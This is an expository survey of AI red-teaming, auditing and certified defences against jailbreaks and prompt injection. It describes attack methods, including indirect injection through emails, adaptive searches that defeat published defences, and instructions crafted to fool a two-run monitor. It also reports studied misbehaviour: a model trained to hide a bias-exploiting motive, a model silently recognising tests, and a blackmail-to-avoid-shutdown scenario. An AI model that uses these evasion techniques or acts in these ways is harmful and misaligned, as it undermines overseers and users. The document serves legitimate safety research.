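The resulting estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation but varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. When the two errors counted about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. Activation extrapolation did better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

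Neither method guarantees that its activations correspond to real inputs, a limitation shared by tampering tests. The fitted distribution may also be wrong in the rare region being estimated. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds. The reference values are also uncertain at very low probabilities, since a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

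### Why an attacker escapes the estimate

All these probabilities depend on what the tester held fixed:

| Estimate | What is random | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues, for one request | The answer | The prompt, the sampling settings and the judge |
| Jones and colleagues | The prompt | The source of prompts and the measure of harm |
| Wu and Hilton | The input | The source of inputs and the target token |
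| Parulekar and Liu | The final activation | The fitted distribution and the target token |

An estimate for one prompt covers an attacker who repeats that prompt, because it gives the chance of success over any number of tries. Jones and colleagues made forecasts that cover attackers whose prompts come from the same source as the test set, but they did not study attackers who adapt their prompts to the model.

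An attacker who searches for a prompt is no longer drawing from the tested population. If $D(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ in that population, the overall failure rate is

$$R = \sum_x D(x)\,P(x)$$

If users' habits change but no prompt becomes more than 1,000 times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise to at most $1{,}000\,R$, so a very low estimate leaves a useful margin for ordinary change. But an attacker can send one chosen prompt every time, which may make it more common by a vastly larger factor. If the test draws random strings of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, each string has a probability of about $10^{-94}$. A failure rate of $10^{-9}$, the lowest in Wu and Hilton's experiments, would still allow about $10^{85}$ strings that cause a failure every time.

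Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution that includes every input the model might receive, so that even one failing input would make the true rate greater than zero. For the twenty-token strings, the tester would then have to distinguish a rate of $10^{-94}$ from zero. Sampling can't do that, so ruling out every failing prompt in a class requires a proof.

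## GPT-Red, human testers and auditors: testing with and without the internals

An adaptive attacker sends a prompt, reads the response and changes the prompt. A tester can do the same without seeing the model's gradients or activations. People have long tested models this way, and other language models now do it on a much larger scale. If this kind of testing finds failures as reliably as searches guided by a model's internals, internal access has to be justified by other benefits, such as explaining failures or ruling them out.

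### Prompt injection

Much of the best outside testing concerns prompt injection, in which text from someone without authority over a model makes it act against the wishes of its user or developer. In a direct injection, the user writes a message to try to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in something read by an AI agent, which is a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser. For example, a user might ask an agent to look for urgent emails, and a marketing email in the inbox might contain an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read.

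Marking an email as read is not prohibited content, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent it. The model has to track who gave each instruction. Success is easier to judge than with harmful text, because a program can usually check the agent's log for the unwanted action.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and about 3% succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

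Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers often don't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what a single-turn attack can achieve. But success rates also depend on skill, so a more skilled attacker can exceed them.

### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The model started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders train against each other.

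In each round, the training program picks a task such as a web search or a coding job, a defender model to carry it out, and a goal for the attacker, GPT-Red, such as sending private data to an outside address. GPT-Red may change one thing that the defender will read, for instance a single search result. It tests and revises its attack on the defender before submitting a final version. GPT-Red gets a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal, unless automatic checks find that the attack broke the rules, for instance by changing files a real attacker could not reach. The defender gets a reward if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task. Both models then learn from the result.

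OpenAI had acknowledged that earlier automated attackers often repeated known tricks or invented new ones that didn't work. Early versions of GPT-Red trained against a single defender also settled on a narrow range of attacks. Training against many defenders encourages the attacker to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each.

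GPT-Red has a limited number of queries. It sometimes sees everything the defender did after reading the attack, and often sees the defender's token probabilities, but it gets no gradients or activations. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, although under the definitions Casper and colleagues use, token probabilities make it grey-box. Few outside testers could match GPT-Red's resources. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

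Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on an internal copy of the 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios were not in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the human red-teamers in 13%, according to *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary OpenAI published in July. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as people when it had to write its attack without querying the defender, and much better when it could query it. GPT-Red did better still, so both the queries and the training helped.

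This doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than the best human testers. The participants varied widely in skill and chose which models and scenarios to work on. The competition also supplied the scenarios and goals, so it didn't test how well people think of new ones, which is part of a human tester's job. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

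GPT-Red's attacks also worked on systems outside its training. Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of them against GPT versions that GPT-Red had not trained on, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. GPT-Red also attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten new scenarios. It did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the easy ones but kept making progress on the hard ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. Its other target was an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

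### Training GPT-5.6 against it

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. One kind of attack GPT-Red discovered imitates the defender's reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's text as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. On the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and that the training did not reduce its general abilities.

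These figures partly measure how well the model learned to resist the attacker it trained against. Wallace and colleagues kept some of the strongest indirect attacks, several datasets and all coding-agent tasks out of training. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks. The tests were deliberately hard, but the model remained much more vulnerable to some attacks than the 0.05% figure suggests.

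GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack in the competition's dataset, apart from one that the grader had scored wrongly. But people wrote those attacks for earlier models, so the test does not show what people could do if they adapted their attacks to GPT-5.6.

Wallace and colleagues call gradient-guided searches "distinct and complementary" to their approach. These searches often require white-box access and many queries, and their results are hard to transfer to new models or settings. They also find different failures. Casper and colleagues point out that gradient searches often produce strings that look like nonsense to people, which someone writing ordinary sentences would be very unlikely to try. A model that resists GPT-Red could still fail on such a string.

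The 84% can't be compared with the success rates of the white-box searches in earlier studies because it measures unwanted actions by an agent. Cakar and colleagues measured harmful text from Llama 2, and Che and colleagues measured correct answers from models that had undergone unlearning. The number of tries and the judges also differed. GPT-Red had less training on getting past refusals than on prompt injection, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would do on the tasks in those studies.

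### Published defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and requests for harmful content. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

For prompt injection, their main automated attack was an evolutionary search. One language model proposes changes to earlier attempts, another comments on the results and scores them from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied set of the best. It used up to 800 queries per scenario and no gradients. The table compares it with a standard attack that always uses the same template:

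| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and PIGuard is a classifier that looks for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times.

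The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of the scenarios, whereas a tester who had used only the fixed attack would have concluded that the model needed no defence. Some defences reduced the search's success rate, but they could also make the agent less useful. Gemini, for example, completed 74% of ordinary tasks without the PIGuard defence and 39% with it.

Nasr and colleagues attacked one defence, RPO, both with and without gradients. RPO adds an optimised prompt meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. A gradient search got past it 96% of the time. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, which used the probabilities of the harmful text but no gradients, succeeded 98% of the time. Both rates are too close to 100% to show which method is stronger, but gradients were unnecessary here. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable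 and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker even without access to the model's internals. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence. With a full description, the attacker model learned to write instructions that applied only in the first of MELON's two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

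Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares many people's combined efforts with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

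Human testers can look much stronger when measured by whether any attempt succeeds than by the share of attempts that succeed. With Prompt Sandwiching in place, only 0.2% of submissions against one version of GPT-5 Mini succeeded, but that was enough to break the defence. The low success rates in Dziemian and colleagues' competition likewise show that most attempts failed, but they don't show that a determined group would fail.

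These results strongly support testing a model from the outside as a way to find failures. They don't show what a tester could learn from the model's internals, because none of the attackers tried to explain why the model behaved as it did.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn activations into readable text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser $V$, takes an activation $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training lowers the average squared error:

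$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)$$

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. To measure progress, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the error with what they would get by always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

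A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than the average. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, changed their order and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

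Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects the model's behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even number. The NLA's description mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model along the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. However, the original behaviour depended heavily on details of the set-up, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

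### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

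In another test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an answer, supported this explanation.

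If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its answers in outside testing may be a poor guide to what it does in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a test of destructive actions during coding, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised the test in 16% of cases, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

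These rates depend on how the researchers counted. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of even one token suggested a test. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, this rule would flag about 5% of responses by mistake. Such errors probably don't explain the whole difference, because the rate in ordinary conversations is low, but they could be more common on text that resembles a test.

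Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also made test prompts more realistic, and the measured rate fell or stayed the same. The rate rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away. These results support using the rate to compare conditions, but not treating it as the true share of cases in which the model recognises a test. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA detected recognition less often than the model openly stated it, probably because the 50 tokens missed the relevant passage.

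### An auditing contest with the target held fixed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured what NLAs add by giving an automated auditor different sets of tools to investigate the same target. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide the reason.

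The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target. Depending on the run, it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder (the tool behind SAE-Audit) or a search of the training data. To win, it had to establish that the target knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits.

Without the training data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for reading the model's internals. The sparse autoencoder found features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them. The NLA mainly helped to explain the odd habits that the auditor found, and did not significantly increase their number.

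Training data could be more useful than activations. When the auditor could search only the data from the first stage, it often found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help further. When it could search the data from every stage, it mostly searched data from the later stages, and the NLA did help.

The comparison needs caution for two reasons. The auditor with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time, on a single artificial target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added a clause to the grading rules because an earlier version gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. They checked the new rules against their own judgments of 22 reports, but the change favours auditors who have such evidence.

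Because the verbaliser is a copy of the target, it may also describe the invented study using information stored in its own weights instead of the activation. This hardly matters for this contest, since that information could only have come from the target's weights. But it would matter to an auditor who wanted to know what the target was computing when it gave a particular answer.

In contrast, the automated auditor in *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to write varied prompts for the target. White-box tools sometimes helped, but some tools that worked well on their own did not help when the auditor had to decide how to use them. *AuditBench* appeared three months before the NLA paper, so it did not test NLAs. The two studies also have different criteria for success, since an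 auditor can often find a strange behaviour by asking enough questions but may need other evidence to find the cause.

### Plausible explanations that are false

NLAs often invent details. A description of a passage about Korean history may include a king or a source that isn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general subject were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

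A claim about the model's reasoning is much harder for an auditor to check than a claim about the text, which the auditor can simply read. It may be convincing because it gives a sensible reason for what the model did, but the verbaliser is a capable language model and might infer such a reason without finding it in the activation. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them with other methods, as it did with the faulty training examples. An NLA may also miss information that the model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so a description that mentions nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is there.

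### How much access auditors need

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who sees only a product's answers can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem. White-box access lets an auditor study each part separately, use gradients to search for failures, and fine-tune the model to look for suppressed abilities. Casper and colleagues expect white-box access to help auditors even when the public will only ever have black-box access.

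They also argue that internal evidence can support stronger claims that a model lacks a particular problem. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. Black-box tests can compare only a limited number of answers. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations which group the user belonged to, that would be better evidence that the model treats both groups the same. But an auditor can try only some classifiers, so failing to find one that works isn't proof.

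The later evidence supports part of this argument. Fine-tuning revealed knowledge in many unlearned models that prompts had barely recovered, and NLAs helped to identify a hidden motive. But Casper and colleagues also describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. That description fits attacks on image classifiers better than attacks on language models, where people, search methods and trained attacker models have done very well without gradients.

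*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on evidence in AI audits, defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, arguing that it creates fewer risks, works for any kind of model and shows how the system behaves in practice. Testing the complete product can reveal failures that a study of the model alone would miss. For example, OpenAI describes how testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined ordinary software flaws with an attack on an AI agent and gained control in about half of their attempts. But if a model can recognise a test, even an audit of the real product may not show how the model behaves with ordinary users.

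Security is a more serious objection to white-box access, because a leak could expose trade secrets or let others misuse the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests remotely on the developer's servers, without the ability to copy the weights, or work in secure rooms at the company. They compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those in financial auditing, could also reduce the risk. But remote access is difficult to design, because the results of some calculations on the weights could let an auditor reconstruct them.

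Cost is another problem, since on-site inspectors and some of the tools are expensive. An NLA for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, took a day and a half to train on 16 high-end processors, not counting the preliminary training. It then writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so using it on every token of a long conversation is impractical. Casper and colleagues reply that a weak audit can also do harm by giving the public false confidence in a system. They add that developers have reasons to limit access even when it is affordable, since an audit may expose poor performance or create legal liability. Besides white-box access, they say, an auditor needs independence and information about how the developer built and uses the system.

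Casper and colleagues also warned that early practice could become a lasting norm. By early 2024, when they wrote, all publicly known outside audits of leading models had been black-box, and companies had lobbied to limit auditors to black-box access. In 2021, for example, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google argued that other methods, such as checking inputs and outputs, would always be better than giving auditors the source code.

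## SmoothLLM: what a mathematical certificate covers

Prompt searches, human testers and auditors all leave most possible prompts untried. A certificate is a proof about every attack in a defined class, including attacks nobody has tried. Language models are too complicated for most such proofs, so researchers usually put a simple procedure around the model and prove something about the procedure. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) used a procedure that combines random changes to the prompt with a majority vote.

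### A vote among altered copies

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each. It runs the model on every copy, and a judge labels each answer as safe or prohibited. The user receives one of the answers with the majority label, and a tie counts as safe. The procedure only requires sending prompts and reading answers, so it works on models whose weights are secret.

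The idea for SmoothLLM came from how easily random character changes disable the strings that GCG, the gradient-guided prompt search, adds to harmful requests. Unchanged, these strings made Vicuna produce prohibited output for 98% of requests and Llama 2 for about half. When Robey and colleagues randomly changed a tenth of the characters in each string, the success rate fell below 1% for some types of change.

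Suppose that each altered copy gets a safe answer with probability $\alpha$. The copies are independent, so with $N$ copies the probability of a safe majority is

$$\Pr(\text{safe majority}) = \sum_{j \ge N/2} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

With five copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five safe answers are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the probability of a safe majority is about 0.942. Voting with an odd number of copies amplifies whichever outcome is more likely. If $\alpha$ were 0.4, the probability of a safe majority would be only 0.317, which is worse than the 0.4 from a single copy.

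The 0.942 applies to a single submission. If SmoothLLM makes new random changes each time, someone who sends the same prompt twelve times has a 51% chance of getting at least one prohibited answer.

### From fragile strings to a guarantee

A certificate needs a value of $\alpha$ for attacks that nobody has found yet. Robey and colleagues get it by assuming that the added string is $k$-unstable, meaning that the attack fails whenever $k$ or more of the string's characters change and works when fewer change.

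The rest is counting. Let the prompt have $L$ characters, with $A$ of them in the added string, and let SmoothLLM change $C$ characters. Ignoring the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character, $\alpha$ is the probability that at least $k$ changes land in the added string:

$$\alpha \approx \sum_{j \ge k} \binom{A}{j}\binom{L-A}{C-j} \bigg/ \binom{L}{C}$$

The original paper prints a different first factor, apparently by mistake, and later work corrects it.

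The average attack on Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. If SmoothLLM changes 10% of the prompt, or 16 characters, the formula gives these results:

| Changes needed to break the attack ($k$) | One copy is safe | Majority of five is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 79% | 94% |
| 12 | 9% | under 1% |

The defence will almost certainly stop an attack that five changed characters break, but will almost certainly fail against one that survives eleven. Changing more characters would help, but it makes ordinary prompts harder to read. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies of each prompt, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. At higher rates, the model sometimes replied that the prompt made no sense, and some judges counted this as prohibited output, whereas the proof assumes that the judge's labels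 are correct.

The proof holds for every string that meets the assumption, but nobody can fully check whether a string does, because there are too many possible changes to test. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about $10^{27}$ ways to change exactly eight characters of a 95-character string. The evidence for the assumption comes from random samples of such changes to strings that GCG had already found.

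GCG doesn't select for strings that still work after being changed, so an attacker who knows about SmoothLLM might search for ones that do. Robey and colleagues tried this using a version of SmoothLLM that let them compute gradients. The resulting attacks were no stronger than ordinary GCG, though this was only one search. SmoothLLM was already less effective against PAIR, in which another language model writes and revises the prompt. It cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

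### A failure rate instead of a threshold

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that success rates fall gradually as more characters change, and don't drop to zero at a fixed number. They therefore call a string $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if the attack still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ when $k$ or more of its characters change. If $X$ is the number of changes that land in the string, then

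$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr(X \ge k)$$

They estimate $\varepsilon$ by fitting the curve $a e^{-bi} + c$ to the attack's success rate after $i$ changes. For GCG on Llama 2, the fitted values are $a = 0.292$, $b = 0.376$ and $c = 0.013$, so the rate falls below 5% at six changes. In their example, a 240-character prompt contains a 100-character added string, and SmoothLLM changes 10% of the prompt. At least six changes then land in the string 97.8% of the time, so $\alpha$ is at least $0.95 \times 0.978$, or about 0.93. Ten copies easily meet the example's target of a 95% chance of a safe majority.

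However, the curve averages over many strings, while the definition applies to each string separately. With no changes, the success rate is only 31%, so most of the strings never worked on Llama 2. After six changes, the rate is 4.4%. If all of these successes came from strings that worked at the start, about 14% of those strings still worked, not 5%.

An average can also hide a dangerous exception. If one string in twenty survived any number of changes and the others survived none, the average success rate would be 5%, but an attacker who had that one string would succeed every time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that attackers don't adapt to the defence, and they recommend refitting the curve for each model and attack. Their bound is therefore much like an estimate of how often a model fails on a fixed population of prompts.

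### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a defence that avoids assumptions about fragility. Before the model answers, erase-and-check runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version as harmful, erase-and-check rejects the prompt.

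If an attacker has added at most $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request. So if the filter recognises the original request as harmful, no added string of up to $d$ tokens can get the request past the filter. This guarantee covers strings that nobody has found yet, however the attacker searches for them.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, and a tester can measure it without running any attacks. The rate was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with a small classifier trained for the task. Those 120 came from the same dataset as the classifier's training examples, so the rate may be lower for other kinds of harmful request. The certificate doesn't cover requests that the filter misses in plain form, or requests that an attacker rewords.

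Covering wider classes of attack takes many more checks. For a 40-token prompt, covering up to 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 checks. If the attacker can scatter the added tokens through the prompt, covering up to six takes about 4.6 million checks. With the small classifier, checking a prompt took 0.32 seconds on average for two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for six. Each check also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless prompt. When the method checked only for tokens added at the end, about 97% of harmless prompts passed with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with the classifier.

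Kumar and colleagues also built faster versions that lose the guarantee because they don't check every possibility. One used the classifier's gradients to choose which tokens to erase and caught 76% of GCG's attacks on the classifier. Another caught over 94% without using gradients. At each step, it tried removing each token and erased the one whose removal made the prompt look most harmful.

### Hiding random parts of a prompt

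Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random selection of the user's tokens from the model (random ablation) but leave the developer's instructions visible. The model classifies many such samples of the same prompt, and the majority result is used. To make this workable, Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from incomplete text.

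Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ of the user's $n$ tokens and each sample shows $k$ of them. The share of samples that contain none of the replaced tokens is

$$\rho = \binom{n-r}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The attack can't affect these samples, but in the worst case it changes the model's judgment on all the others. If $p$ is the share of samples that the model judged correctly before the attack, the majority is certain to stay correct only if

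$$p - (1-\rho) > \tfrac12$$

The paper's proof leads to this condition, but its theorem and algorithm use a weaker one, which undermines the main result. In the recommended setting, each sample shows 70% of the tokens, so a single replaced token appears in 70% of the samples. If the model misjudged all of these, the majority would be wrong, so the proof can't certify safety against even one replacement. The paper nevertheless reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG.

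If the model saw only 10% of the tokens in each sample, the correct condition could allow up to six replacements. But at that setting it scored 34.2% on MMLU, compared with 67.9% when it saw 70% of the tokens and 25% for random guessing.

Cheng and colleagues also report that the defence cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. This measurement doesn't depend on the faulty condition, but it is only an ordinary test result. The proof also covers only tokens that an attacker replaces, whereas GCG adds new ones.

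### Attacks written in ordinary language

An attacker can also disguise a harmful request as a role play or a hypothetical story. Such a prompt has no fragile string for SmoothLLM to break and no added ending for erase-and-check to remove. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested the defences on 100 prompts of this kind, mostly from public sources. They predicted that SmoothLLM would do no better than an undefended model, and that erase-and-check would do equally well however much it erased.

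Both predictions held. Across six open models, the attacks succeeded on average 13.33% of the time without a defence, 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 13.16% with erase-and-check. The average rate with erase-and-check was the same whether it removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

Four of the models refused every prompt even without a defence, so SmoothLLM could improve only the other two. It lowered the attack success rate from 56% to 49% on Granite 4.1 but raised it from 24% to 38% on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues conclude that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but they compared 30 pairs of models and defences, so one or two such results are unsurprising.

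With erase-and-check, the attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from zero to 11%. A filter that only rejects prompts can't make a model comply more often, so some of these differences must come from random variation, the judge or the set-up. The audit gives good evidence that the defences didn't help much, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

These results don't contradict the proofs, because the prompts fall outside the classes the proofs cover. But such prompts are easy to find, and attackers have no reason to stay within a certified class. The certificates also cover only single prompts. Pratap and colleagues spread requests over four turns while a different defence monitored the conversation, and DeepSeek-R1 gave prohibited answers in 75.7% of conversations.

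### The argument that some prompt always works

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that no guarantee for a model on its own can cover prompts of every length. If training leaves a behaviour with any probability above zero, they say, some prompt can bring it out. Their theorem describes the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ with a small weight $w$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

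$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+$$

By Bayes' rule, a prompt $s$ changes the balance between the two:

$$\frac{w(s)}{1-w(s)} = \frac{w}{1-w} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that the bad component would be much more likely to write therefore gives that component more weight. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence written by the bad component raises the logarithm of the last ratio by at least $\beta$ on average. A long enough prompt can then outweigh any fixed $w$, however small. They score behaviour from −1 to 1 and prove that a prompt of

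$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac1w + \ln\frac1\varepsilon + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences can bring the model's average score to within $\varepsilon$ of the bad component's level. For example, if $w$ is one in 500 million, $\beta$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, three sentences are enough. Halving $w$ adds only 0.07 of a sentence. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds about 0.7.

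To test the mechanism, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and used the copy's sentences to prompt the original chat model. After a few sentences, the original often became disagreeable too. This fits the theory, but the copy is only a stand-in for a component of the original, and disagreeable remarks are much milder than most of what safety training targets.

One reply is that a probability above zero is not enough for the theorem to apply. A model might ignore its prompt and give a prohibited answer once in a billion times. The behaviour would always be possible, but no prompt would make it more likely. The theorem doesn't cover this model, because it requires a component that behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest however long the prompt gets. Wolf and colleagues argue that training on text from many sources makes a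 mixture of components a natural assumption, but they leave open how closely real models match their assumptions.

Another reply is that developers can limit prompt length. Wolf and colleagues agree that this could work in theory, since a smaller $w$ requires a longer prompt. But if a three-sentence prompt is enough, a strict limit would also block many ordinary requests. Wolf and colleagues also found signs that safety training makes the bad component easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompt needed.

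The theorem also covers less than its conclusion suggests. It applies to the next sentence a model writes, but detailed instructions for something dangerous might take pages. It assumes that nothing outside the model checks the prompt or the answer, and that nobody steers the model's activations during use. A developer who accepts the theorem could therefore still use a certified filter such as erase-and-check, whose certificate covers short additions to requests that the filter already recognises as harmful.
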